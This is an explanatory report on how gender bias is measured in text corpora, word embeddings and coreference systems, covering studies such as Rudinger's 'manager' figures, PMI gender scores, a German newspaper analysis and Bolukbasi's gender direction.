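# Gender bias in word embeddings and coreference systems, compared with corpus studies of gendered language

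## Gendered usage, word representations and system behaviour

Gender bias in language is studied in linguistics, the social sciences and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle text. Researchers use the phrase for three things. It can mean a pattern in what people wrote, such as how often a newspaper mentions women and in which jobs. It can mean a pattern in the numbers that a program has computed for words after processing a lot of such writing. Or it can mean a pattern in the answers of a finished program, for instance when it decides whom the word "she" refers to. Short names for the three are usage, representation and behaviour.

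Gendered usage, word representations and system behaviour are related because programs learn from text. The methods for studying them differ, however, so a number for one is not necessarily evidence about another. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) studies bias in natural language and bias in language models in separate chapters, with separate tools for each.

### Texts, vectors and answers

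A corpus is a defined collection of texts, gathered so that the language in it can be counted or analysed. In *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution*, for example, Bergsma and Lin (2006) used 85 gigabytes of news articles they had collected from the web over one year. A corpus study of gendered usage examines how often, in what roles and with what words people of each gender appear in a corpus.

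To answer that question by computer, a researcher needs a gendered word list, which is a set of words that stand for each gender. A short one might have "she", "woman" and "mother" on one side and "he", "man" and "father" on the other. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, made a longer list by merging several from the web, most of them meant for learners of English, and filtering the result by hand. The list limits what a study can find. If an article refers to a woman only as "the minister", a count based on these words misses her.

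A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a model learns for a word from the words found around it. This relies on an idea linguists proposed in the 1950s, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and could be drawn as an arrow on paper, with the invented values (1, 3) for "she", (3, 1) for "he" and (1, 2) for "nurse". The arrow for "she" would rise steeply, the one for "he" would lie nearly flat, and the one for "nurse" would point in nearly the same direction as "she".

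Cosine similarity measures that closeness. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For "she" and "nurse" it is (1×1 + 3×2) / (√10 × √5), or about 0.99; for "he" and "nurse" it is about 0.71. In this toy space, "nurse" is therefore closer to "she" than to "he". Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers for each word, and the individual numbers seldom have an identifiable meaning. A cosine is not a proportion, so a value of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of nurses are women, or that 99% of the nurses in the corpus are.

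The most important task for studying system behaviour here is coreference resolution, which means deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. *WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) gives the sentence "The cashier told the customer that her card was declined", where "her" refers to the customer. If the sentence ends with "her shift ended soon" instead, "her" refers to the cashier. The pronoun's gender is the same in both, so people use what they know about cards and shifts to tell whom it refers to. A program may instead use, for example, how often "her" appeared with "cashier" in the text it was trained on.

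### The occupation "manager"

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that women held 38.5% of manager jobs in US employment statistics, but that 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in web news were female. The three coreference systems tested in the paper never treated a manager as female.

The 38.5% comes from a labour survey and is the share of managers in the United States who are women, with each manager counted once. It does not measure usage, representation or behaviour, but findings about all three can be compared with it.

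The 5.18% is a usage figure, of the kind corpus studies produce. Rudinger and colleagues took it from a table of noun genders that Bergsma and Lin had compiled automatically from 85 gigabytes of news articles. A program parsed every sentence and recorded the path, or chain of grammatical links, between an expression and a later pronoun. Some paths nearly always join two mentions of the same person, like the one in "Dick lost his job", but others seldom do, like the one in "John needs his support", where "his" refers to somebody else. To tell the two kinds apart, Bergsma and Lin looked at paths with a pronoun at each end and computed how often both pronouns belonged to the same group ("I" and "my", as against "I" and "his"). They trusted a path if that share was high. Each time a trusted path joined a noun to "she" or "her", the noun's feminine count went up by one.

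The table's entry for "wife" gives some idea of the size of the procedure's errors. The word comes out as 83.3% feminine and 9.9% masculine, with the remainder split between neuter and plural. Nearly all of the 9.9% must be error, and it is almost twice the female share for "manager", 5.18%. That share is therefore too uncertain to report to two decimal places, but it does support the conclusion that managers in web news were overwhelmingly male.

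The 5.18% figure is a share of mentions, whereas the survey's 38.5% is a share of people employed as managers. A baseball manager who is in the news every day of the season adds hundreds of mentions, while a personnel manager who never appears in the news adds none. The gap therefore reflects at least two things, whom the news covers and how it writes about them, and the two figures alone cannot separate them. Across the occupations that Rudinger and colleagues examined, the female share in the news rose with the female share in employment (a correlation of 0.67) but was systematically lower, and for "doctor" it was 9.2%.

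The zero measures system behaviour. It comes from short test sentences that mention an occupation and a second person and differ only in the gender of the pronoun, and it records how often a system links "she" to the manager rather than to the other person. The test is small, with only twelve sentences for each occupation. Four of them have a female pronoun, and the manager is the right answer in two of those four. A faultless system would therefore link "she" to the manager half the time, whatever the makeup of the workforce. The zero is thus a shortfall from 50%, and presenting it alongside the 38.5% as the last step in a single series is a little misleading.

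Rudinger and colleagues read the three figures as showing that bias grows from stage to stage. This reading has some support, since all three systems use Bergsma and Lin's table, which gave the skew in the news text a direct route into them. But the zero would look the same without that skew. As Rudinger and colleagues point out, a coreference system has to make a discrete choice. A system that always chose the more frequent gender would not link "she" to a manager at either 38.5% or 5.18%, because both are below half. The zero shows that the systems overuse gender, but not how much of that overuse comes from the news text.

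None of the three figures measures word representations. An embedding study would report how much closer the vector for "manager" is to a set of male words than to a set of female words. That difference in cosine similarity does not convert naturally into a percentage of managers, mentions or test sentences.

### Gender of words, of grammar and of people

The word "female" means different things across these figures. Cao and Daumé draw on sociolinguistics to separate several senses of gender that NLP papers tend to treat as one.

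Lexical gender is a property of a word, so "mother", "Mrs." and "actress" are female whether or not they refer to a particular person. "Actor" is harder to classify because it is lexically male in some varieties of English, while in others it only makes people think of a man.

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes according to the forms that other words take alongside them. Stańczak explains that in the German for "a beautiful stork built this nest", the noun for stork is masculine and the noun for nest is neuter, and the adjective and the demonstrative change their endings to match. The masculine noun does not indicate the bird's sex, just as Spanish *persona* is feminine even when the person is a man. Most linguists hold that English has no grammatical gender, so it is convenient to study but a poor guide to other languages. Someone who counts the German pronoun *sie* as a sign of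 women will also count references to lamps and newspapers, because the German nouns for them are feminine.

People's gender includes how they experience and express it, and also social gender, the roles and traits that a society expects of them. Many listeners who hear that someone's cousin is a librarian will picture a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" refers only to women.

An English pronoun conveys what Cao and Daumé call referential gender, the gender that an expression ascribes to the particular person it refers to. The writer chooses the pronoun and can be mistaken about the person's gender. Some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" off it. Some people go by "they", or by a newer pronoun such as "ze". Articles written before a person transitioned still use the old pronoun. A pronoun also need not refer to a particular person. In a handbook's "a manager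 must know his staff", "his" may be a masculine generic, a masculine form used for people of any gender, but a simple count will record it as a reference to a man.

A pronoun is therefore only a proxy for a person's gender. It is probably adequate in a large corpus of English news, where most people use the pronoun a reader would expect. It fails for people who belong to small groups or whose pronouns writers do not respect, and a larger corpus will not fix that. Researchers have seldom made this distinction. Cao and Daumé reviewed about 150 NLP papers that mention gender, and of the 27 that dealt with both linguistic and social gender, 11.1% distinguished between them. Gautam and colleagues make the same criticism of the test behind the "manager" figures, which varies pronouns and then compares the results with employment statistics for men and women. Rudinger and colleagues had stated that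 their gender categories reflected the limits of the available data, so the disagreement is about how much can be inferred from the comparison.

### Harm, and the use of the word "bias"

The figures so far show imbalances, but an imbalance is not in itself a wrong. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of 146 papers on bias in NLP systems, 54 of them about embeddings and 20 about coreference. They argue that calling a system's behaviour biased means judging it harmful, yet most of the papers did not state which behaviours were harmful, how, to whom and why.

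"Language (Technology) is Power", a survey of research on bias in language processing, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. The motives stated in the surveyed papers often did not match what was measured. Thirty papers named allocational harm among their motives, but four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Another 23 gave a vague motive or none. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite distant effects, such as those on the screening of job applications, without measuring them.

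Blodgett and colleagues want authors to state what the harm is and the values that lead them to judge it harmful, and to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right. They also want authors to start from the experience of the people affected and from research outside NLP on language and social hierarchy.

Stańczak adopts a short definition of gender bias as systematic unequal treatment based on gender. This fits a program that rejects women's applications, but it is hard to apply to a cosine between word vectors, because nobody has yet treated anybody in any way. Blodgett and colleagues ask authors to explain the missing steps between the vector and the person.

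Their survey left out papers that use NLP to measure bias in text itself or in the world, so its criticism does not directly apply to corpus studies. A count can be purely descriptive, and the statement that 5.18% of mentions were female can be checked without any theory of harm. But the demand applies fully to a researcher who calls that figure biased. The researcher then needs to explain whether the fault lies with reporters who pass over women or with firms that do not promote them. The researcher also needs to say whether the injured party is the woman who goes unquoted or the reader who comes to picture every manager as a man.

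The critique by Blodgett and colleagues has been cited often but seems to have had less effect. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. More than half of those 155 appeared after the critique was published. One exception is *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German. It defines gender bias as differences between gender-defined social groups, lists the types it tests for, classes them broadly as representational harm, and acknowledges that a two-gender scheme leaves people out.

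### Three questions to put to a bias figure

A reader can understand much of what a gender bias figure means by asking what the researchers measured the bias in, what baseline they used, and which people the figure concerns.

A figure for gender bias can describe text, word vectors or a system's output, and its meaning depends on which text, vectors or system was measured. A figure measured from vectors describes associations that a model has learned, so a claim about what journalists write needs further evidence.

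The choice of baseline can change even the direction of a measured bias. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) counts a model as unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to men and women, on the ground that there is no true distribution of emotions by gender to compare with. Studies of occupations can use workforce data instead, but they must choose which occupational category to compare with. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2025, women are 41.8% of people in management occupations, 79.6% of human resources managers and 8.5% of construction managers. If a fifth of the construction managers in a corpus were women, women would be heavily under-represented relative to an even split, but their share would be more than twice that in actual employment.

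Figures on gender bias differ in whether they concern women or men, and also in whether they concern the people a text describes, the people who wrote it or the people who use a system. Harm to one of these groups is not the same as harm to another. A figure can also leave some people out. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) argues that research on word associations stays superficial because it takes the categories of gender for granted, while much of the harm to transgender and gender-diverse people comes from how models construct those categories. The "manager" figure has a similar gap because Bergsma and Lin's table has only masculine, feminine, neuter and plural columns, and counts a manager whom an article calls "they" as plural.

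## Counting gendered usage in a corpus

Some corpus studies of gendered usage use a few hundred articles, which annotators read word by word, while others use more than a million books, too many for anyone to read. Both kinds follow much the same order. Researchers choose the texts, decide what counts as a gendered mention, count the mentions, convert the counts to rates, read a sample of the passages behind them, and test whether chance could explain the result.

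### From choosing texts to testing for chance

The choice of texts can decide the result of a count. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*, had two annotators mark every expression that refers to a person in 261 German press texts. In reports from the news agency DPA, 80.4% of the personal nouns whose context revealed a gender referred to men. In the women's magazine *Brigitte*, the figure was 38.7%. A researcher who had collected only the DPA reports would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had collected only *Brigitte*.

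Studies of change over time need the same kinds of text at each date. Baker (2010), in *Will Ms ever be as frequent as Mr?*, compared four corpora of British English, from 1931, 1961, 1991 and 2006. The corpora are equal in size and sample press, fiction, general prose and learned writing in the same way, so a difference between 1931 and 2006 is unlikely to come from, say, a larger share of novels.

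Deciding what counts as a gendered mention is harder than it looks, as this invented news item shows: "Anna Weber's deputy resigned on Monday. 'She never listened,' he told reporters. 'A good editor trusts his writers.'" A search for pronouns finds one female form and two male ones. But the item mentions one woman and one man twice each, Weber by name and as "she", and her deputy by his job and as "he". The search misses the name and the job, and it counts the "his" that refers to a hypothetical editor. It also doesn't separate quotations from the reporter's own words, so it doesn't show that "She never listened" is the deputy's opinion of Weber.

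Before counting, researchers need rules for names, job titles, hypothetical people and quoted speech. To count people rather than words, some use a coreference program, which links each pronoun to a name or noun. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026) does this for English-language fiction from 1771 to 1930. The study divides the novels into windows of about 500 words and keeps the 22,197 windows, out of 35,434, in which the program found more mentions of male than of female characters. Such programs make mistakes, particularly on old prose, so the study also counts pronouns directly. In the windows it kept, male forms made up 75% to 77% of third-person pronouns in every period. This steady share suggests that the program did not get much worse on the oldest novels, but it does not show that the program linked each "he" to the right man, since the share would be the same whichever men the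 pronouns referred to.

A raw count grows with the amount of text, so researchers divide it by another number, and the choice of divisor determines what the result measures. Dividing the count of "she" by the total number of words in the corpus gives the pronoun's share of the text. Dividing the count of "he" by the count of "she" compares the two pronouns but doesn't show whether both became rarer.

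To find out what the hits mean, researchers read a sample of them in a concordance, which lists each hit with the words around it. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, compared "man", "woman" and "person" in science fiction and general fiction by hiding the word and recording which words a language model put in its place. Before sampling, they labelled each "man" by its sense and discarded the uses that meant humankind. Annotators can classify the same word differently. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues report that in the German press texts, at least one of two annotators marked 11,375 words as part of a reference to a person, and the two agreed on the type of 8,840 of them, or 78%.

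A test for chance checks whether another sample of the same kind would have given the same result. Liu and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "science fiction" and "general fiction" many times and records how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. For a hidden "man", 30.1% of the model's guesses in science fiction were gender-neutral words, against 27.7% in general fiction. Shuffling would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but the gap is still small, at 2.4 percentage points.

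### Pronoun frequency

Pronouns are the easiest gendered words to count in English, because there are few of them and the set has hardly changed in a century. *Male and Female Pronoun Use in U.S. Books Reflects Women's Status, 1900–2008* (Twenge, Campbell and Gentile, 2012) counted "he", "him", "his" and "himself" against "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" in 1,182,400 American books from the Google Books database. Between 1900 and 1945, the books had about 3.5 male pronouns for every female one. The ratio rose to 4.5 by the mid-1960s, then fell to about 2 by the 2000s.

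The ratio of male to female pronouns was lower in years when women earned more of the degrees, worked in larger numbers and married later. The correlations run from −0.64 for bachelor's degrees to −0.91 for law degrees and for age at first marriage. They are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because any two series that drift steadily over a century will correlate. The turning points are better evidence, since the ratio climbed after the Second World War, when women's status fell or stagnated, and dropped from about 1968, when their status began to rise. Between 1900 and 1945, however, the ratio stayed flat, although women's status rose and Twenge and colleagues had predicted that the ratio would fall. Male and female pronouns both became rarer in those years, but at roughly the same rate, so the ratio does not show the change.

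Generic uses of "he" also complicate the ratio of "he" to "she". Suppose a year's books contain 350 "he" for every 100 "she", and 50 of the 350 are generic. If writers replace those 50 with "he or she", the books contain 350 "he" and 150 "she", and the ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.3 even though the books mention no more women than before. Twenge and colleagues accept such changes as part of what the ratio reflects, because people with more progressive views of women's roles also favour inclusive language. But the changes distort the ratio as a measure of how much authors wrote about women.

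Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, count 11.8 million occurrences of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in the English Wikipedia of April 2021, a ratio of 3.4. The imbalance depends heavily on which gendered words are counted. "Man" is 1.9 times as frequent as "woman", and "son" 1.8 times as frequent as "daughter", but "girl" is more frequent than "boy", and "female" occurs 282,159 times against 181,471 for "male". One likely reason is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to state what is unusual, such as specifying an engineer's gender only when she is female. The word "female" may therefore be frequent in texts about fields where women are scarce.

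Baker's list was wider, covering pronouns, the words "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", job nouns such as "chairman", "spokesperson" and "policewoman", and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". Titles of address became rarer, which Baker attributed mainly to growing informality and only partly to efforts to avoid sexist language, according to the sociology site The Society Pages. Linguistics Research Digest (2013), a blog that summarises papers in the field, reports that "feminism" and "feminist" occurred 3 times in Baker's 1931 corpus and 59 times in the 2006 one. The raw counts are directly comparable because the corpora are equal in size, but they do not measure whether the writers of 2006 approved of feminism.

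### Neighbouring words

Linguists study what writers say about men and women through collocates, the words that tend to occur near a given word. Pearce (2008), in *Investigating the Collocational Behaviour of MAN and WOMAN in the BNC*, did this for the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of British English. He used Sketch Engine, a tool that sorts a word's collocates by their grammatical relation to it. If "murder" often occurs near "man", for example, the men may be killers or victims, and a plain count of collocates combines the two cases. Listing the verbs that have "man" as their subject separates the killers from the victims.

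A word can occur often near a search term without being strongly associated with it. The Scottish Corpus has a web tool, the *collocate cloud*, that shows frequency and association separately. The size of a collocate reflects how often it occurs within five words of the search term, and its brightness reflects how much it tends to occur near that term rather than elsewhere. In the cloud for "woman", "the" is large because it often occurs near "woman", but it should be dim because it also occurs often near other words.

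### A score for association, and its interval

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, turned the strength of association into a gender score. They start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Write A for a list of female words ("she", "her", "woman", "daughter" and four others), B for the matching male list, and x for the word under study. Then

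PMI(x, A) = log [ p(x, A) / (p(x) × p(A)) ]

where p(x, A) is the probability that x occurs within a set distance, here ten words, of a word from A. Dividing p(x, A) by p(A) gives p(x | A), the probability of finding x given that the place is near a female word. The formula therefore shortens to log [ p(x | A) / p(x) ]. The gender score is the female PMI minus the male one:

score = log [ p(x | A) / p(x) ] − log [ p(x | B) / p(x) ] = log [ p(x | A) / p(x | B) ]

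The overall frequency of x cancels out, so the score compares only the rates at which x occurs near female and male words. A score of 0 means that x is equally likely near either, and a positive score means that it is more likely near female words. In the English Wikipedia of 2014, "nurse" scored 1.316. The score is a natural logarithm, and e^1.316 = 3.73, so "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male ones.

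An invented example shows why the counts are divided by the number of contexts. A corpus has 100,000 word positions near a female word (female contexts) and 400,000 near a male word (male contexts). "Nurse" fills 300 of the female contexts and 400 of the male ones, so its raw count is higher near male words. But its rate is 0.3% in female contexts and 0.1% in male ones, so it is three times as likely near a female word, and its score is log 3, or 1.10.

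The score also has a margin of error. When x is rare in both kinds of context, as nearly every single word is, the ratio of rates is almost the same as an odds ratio, so the standard formula for odds ratios gives the score a standard error of about √(1/300 + 1/400) = 0.076. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 0.95 to 1.25, which corresponds to ratios from about 2.6 to 3.5. In a corpus a hundredth of the size, with 3 hits in 1,000 female contexts and 4 in 4,000 male ones, the ratio is still 3, but its interval runs from 0.67 to 13.4. That interval includes 1, so the smaller corpus gives no good evidence of any association.

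The formula treats every occurrence as independent evidence, but a single long article about one nurse may supply fifty of the 300 hits, in which case the interval will be too narrow. Repeatedly resampling whole articles and recomputing the score would give a more accurate interval. Researchers who test many words also need to correct for false positives, since about one in twenty unbiased words will pass a 5% test. Valentini and colleagues made this correction when they tested a list of occupations, and most still had scores significantly different from zero.

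An older score mixes the strength of an association with the amount of evidence for it. In *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011) wanted to find out which everyday actions people think of as masculine or feminine. They took the number of male occurrences of a phrase, subtracted the number expected from the male share across all phrases, and divided by the standard deviation. In the invented corpus the male share is 80%, so the expected number of male occurrences among the 700 gendered occurrences of "nurse" is 560. The actual number is 400, which gives a score of −15. In the corpus a hundredth the size, the score is −1.5, although "nurse" is associated with women just as strongly. Ranking by this score therefore favours frequent phrases.

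Herdağdelen and Baroni studied the association between actions and gender in two corpora. In British web pages, they used the pronouns and names around each action to identify the gender of the people described. On Twitter, they used account holders' first names to identify the gender of the people writing. They report a correlation of 0.47 between the corpus scores and people's ratings of 441 actions.

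How often a corpus mentions men and women is a separate finding from which words it associates with them. In the invented corpus, male contexts outnumber female ones by four to one, and "nurse" is three times as likely in the female ones. If the writers doubled their coverage of women but described them in the same way, "nurse" would account for 600 of 200,000 female contexts. The imbalance in coverage would halve, and the score would stay at log 3. Shuffling all the words of Wikipedia would instead remove the associations but keep the imbalance. "He" would still occur 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million, but neither would have any particular connection with "nurse". Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues call the difference in frequency a type of bias in itself, which counting can measure, and they use the score only for the contexts in which men and women appear.

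Neither number gives the share of nurses who are male or female. "He thanked the nurse" counts as a male context for "nurse" whatever the nurse's gender. In many of the 400 male contexts, the male word may refer to a patient, doctor or husband, and a program or a reader has to work out who it refers to before these can be separated from mentions of male nurses.

### People, roles and quotations in a German newspaper

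Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, counted people rather than words. Their corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles published between 1980 and 2024 in the *taz*, a left-leaning Berlin daily. A program finds people's names and nouns such as "mother" in each article, groups each person's names, and links pronouns to that person by coreference resolution. It files each person under "she/her" or "he/him" according to their main pronoun. It then records each mention, whether the person is the subject or object of a verb, and whether the article quotes them directly or paraphrases them. The report for 2023 covers 10,019 texts.

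| 2023 | she/her | he/him | she/her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,892 | 9,194 | 42.8% |
| Mentions | 35,595 | 56,044 | 38.8% |
| – by name | 22,544 | 36,047 | 38.5% |
| – by pronoun | 13,051 | 19,997 | 39.5% |
| Grammatical subjects | 18,625 | 30,303 | 38.1% |
| Grammatical objects | 1,119 | 1,540 | 42.1% |
| Direct quotations | 6,501 | 10,588 | 38.0% |
| Indirect quotations | 2,529 | 4,215 | 37.5% |

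Women are 42.8% of the people but receive 38.8% of the mentions, because an article mentions a woman 5.2 times on average and a man 6.1 times. A count of people alone would understate the gap. The program counts people separately in each article, so someone who appears in two articles is counted twice.

Grammatical role is a rough measure of agency, on the assumption that the subject acts and the object is acted on. Women make up a larger share of objects than of subjects, which Urchs and colleagues interpret, across the whole corpus, as a sign that the newspaper gives women less agency. But the proportions within each gender are nearly the same. Among mentions with a known role, 94.3% of women's are subjects, compared with 95.2% of men's. Kjellmer found a similar pattern in American and British texts in 1986, according to Lancaster University's *Corpora and Sociolinguistics*, with far fewer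 female words than male ones but similar proportions of subjects and objects. Quotation in the *taz* also follows this pattern. Men have more direct and indirect quotations, but 72.0% of women's quotations are direct, compared with 71.5% of men's. The imbalance in 2023 is mostly in how much the newspaper wrote about women, with little difference in grammatical role or type of quotation.

Urchs and colleagues also compute a role score for single articles, but it mixes how often each gender appears with which grammatical role it fills. For each gender, they add 1 to the number of subjects and 1 to the number of objects, then divide the first by the second. They flag the article if the scores for women and men differ by more than 0.5. If three men are subjects and no woman appears, the men score 4/1 and the women 1/1, so the article is flagged with a difference of 3. The roughly 17,800 articles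 they removed to balance the corpus contained only men, and most had this flag, which in their case reflects the absence of women.

The yearly report also ranks the adjectives used with each gender by frequency. "Letzten" ("last") heads both lists because it is a common word. "Junge" ("young") comes second for women, with 130 occurrences, but is missing from the men's top ten, where the tenth adjective has 113. The word appears more often with women even though they are mentioned far less than men, so the difference in association is real. The women's top ten nouns include "mother", "children" and "daughter", while the men's include "president" and "party".

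All these numbers depend on the program. *taz2024full* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same newspaper, also reports figures for 2023. In that report, women are 47.0% of the people (8,073 women and 9,088 men) and have 45.3% of the mentions (49,626, against 60,008 for men). The newspaper had not changed, so the difference from the figures above must come from how the two versions of the program found and counted people. The two versions differ by six percentage points in women's share of mentions, which is more than many studies report as a trend. Both versions leave out anyone to whom the program could not link a pronoun, and Urchs, Thurner and colleagues note that coreference resolution is less accurate in German than one would like.

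### Masculine generics

German gives the clearest example of why masculine generics have to be identified by reading. The plural *Wissenschaftler* can mean male scientists, as in a panel of "three *Wissenschaftler* and one *Wissenschaftlerin*", where the feminine ending marks the woman. It can also mean scientists of any gender, as in "the *Wissenschaftler* do not yet agree". Readers can tell which is meant only from the context, which is sometimes several paragraphs away. For this reason, Müller-Spitzer and colleagues had their annotators read whole texts instead of excerpts.

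In the corpus, masculine generics made up 25.0% of all personal nouns, and masculine nouns for specific men made up 22.9%. A search that counted every masculine noun as a reference to a man would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Another 27.3% were nouns such as *Person* or *Kind* ("child"), which, like Spanish *persona*, can refer to people of any gender. Masculine generics can also refer to specific people. One article introduces Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman by name and then calls them *die Psychologen*, a masculine plural that covers one woman and one man.

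In the newsroom study, the program marked 8,081 of the 10,019 texts from 2023, or 81%, as containing a masculine generic. This figure needs more caution than the pronoun counts. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues argued a year earlier that no program could yet tell generic from specific masculines, and the *taz* results partly support this. In the earlier report on the same year, the marker averaged 0.31 per text instead of 0.81. The annotators, who read the sentences themselves, found masculine generics in 163 of their 261 texts, or 62%. Those texts come from other publications and years, so the 62% cannot be used to correct the *taz* figure.

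Whether to leave out masculine generics depends on the research question. A study of whom a newspaper covers should not count them as men, because they do not refer to particular men. But readers may still picture men when they read them. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which masculine generics brought men to mind more readily than women, so a study of whom readers picture should include them.

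## Measuring gender associations in word embeddings

A corpus count links "nurse" to women only where "nurse" occurs near a female word, but a word embedding can link them without this because it gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. How programs compute these vectors also explains several of the errors researchers make when they measure gender in embeddings.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

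Most early research on bias in embeddings used vectors from the programs word2vec or GloVe. The skip-gram version of word2vec starts by giving every word two vectors of random numbers, a word vector for when it is the current word and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. It then goes through the corpus word by word. At "nurse" in "the nurse read the chart", it takes a real neighbour, such as "chart", and slightly adjusts the numbers to raise the dot product of the word vector for "nurse" and the context vector for "chart". (The dot product is the cosine before division by the vectors' lengths.) It also draws a few random words from the vocabulary, perhaps "volcano" and "Tuesday", and adjusts the numbers to lower their dot products with "nurse". After billions of such steps, the word vectors are used as the embedding.

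The results are close to something a researcher could calculate from counts. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, cite a proof by Levy and Goldberg that skip-gram in effect aims for

(word vector of w) · (context vector of c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

where k is the number of random words per real neighbour. If "nurse" occurs near "hospital" 20 times as often as chance would predict, and k is 5, the target is log 20 − log 5, or about 1.39.

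GloVe explicitly counts how often each word occurs near each other word, then fits vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of their count. If those constants roughly equal the logarithms of the words' own frequencies, as some researchers have conjectured, the dot product is again the PMI plus a constant.

If "nurse" and "midwife" are equally associated with "hospital", "ward", "shift" and every other word, their vectors have the same targets for thousands of dot products. A vector has only about 300 numbers, and in general just one choice of those numbers comes closest to meeting all the targets, so the two words end up with nearly the same vector even if they never occur in the same sentence. This link through shared neighbours is a second-order association, whereas a first-order association links words that occur near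 each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", which are close in an embedding because writers use city names in similar ways.

Second-order association can partly compensate for reporting bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) report that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so counting these two phrases would make nursing look like a male job. But in the embedding they studied, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

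### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each word. They kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1.

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives their difference. In the two-number example from the start of the report, this is (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2). "Nurse", at (1, 2), has a cosine of 0.32 with this difference, so it lies on the "she" side. But a single pair is unreliable. "Man", for instance, can also mean humankind, and it can be a verb or an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences for ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts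 for the most variation in a set of vectors. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, and they called it the gender direction.

To check that the pairs capture what people mean by gender, American crowd workers supplied words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress". Classifying each word by whether it was closer to the female or the male member of a pair gave accuracies from 75% for Mary–John to 93% for daughter–son. The direction is still not a pure measure of gender. Even the word "male" falls on its female side, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse".

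For occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues first used the simpler line from "he" to "she". They projected each occupation's vector onto this line, measuring how far the vector extends along it. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most female, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" the most male. The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' judgments of which jobs are stereotypically female or male. Their rank correlation with positions in a GloVe embedding of web pages was 0.81, so the pattern does not depend on one program or corpus.

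A summary figure for the whole embedding, DirectBias, uses the gender direction g from the ten pairs:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The sum runs over a list N of words that should be gender-neutral, |N| is the number of words in N, and c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, DirectBias is the average absolute cosine between these words and the gender direction. For 327 occupations it was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues interpreted as showing that many occupation words have a substantial gender component.

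Reading a DirectBias score this way requires a baseline. In 300 dimensions, a random vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction. Real word vectors are not random, so this is only a rough yardstick, but it suggests that an embedding without any gender pattern would still score well above zero. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* that DirectBias ignores signs, so it measures departure from neutrality whether or not the departure follows a stereotype. The score would be the same if "nurse" leaned male and "engineer" leaned female as if they leaned the other way by equal amounts.

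Gender can also affect how close two apparently neutral words are to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. To measure it, they removed the gender component from both vectors, rescaled them to length 1, and calculated the share of the original similarity that was lost. The share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" but −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", since pitching is part of softball regardless of the player's gender. A later section examines their procedure for removing the gender component from neutral words.

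### Analogies and the answers they exclude

The example in the paper's title comes from the analogy task. Given "man is to king as woman is to x", a program computes king − man + woman and returns the word with the closest vector, ideally "queen". The Google News vectors give "homemaker" when "computer programmer" replaces "king".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a more systematic version, in which the researcher supplies only "she" and "he" and the program finds the other pair. It scores every pair of words x and y by the cosine between she − he and x − y, or gives the pair 0 if x and y are more than a distance of 1 apart. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 pairs it generated. At least five of the ten found a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and at least five judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king.

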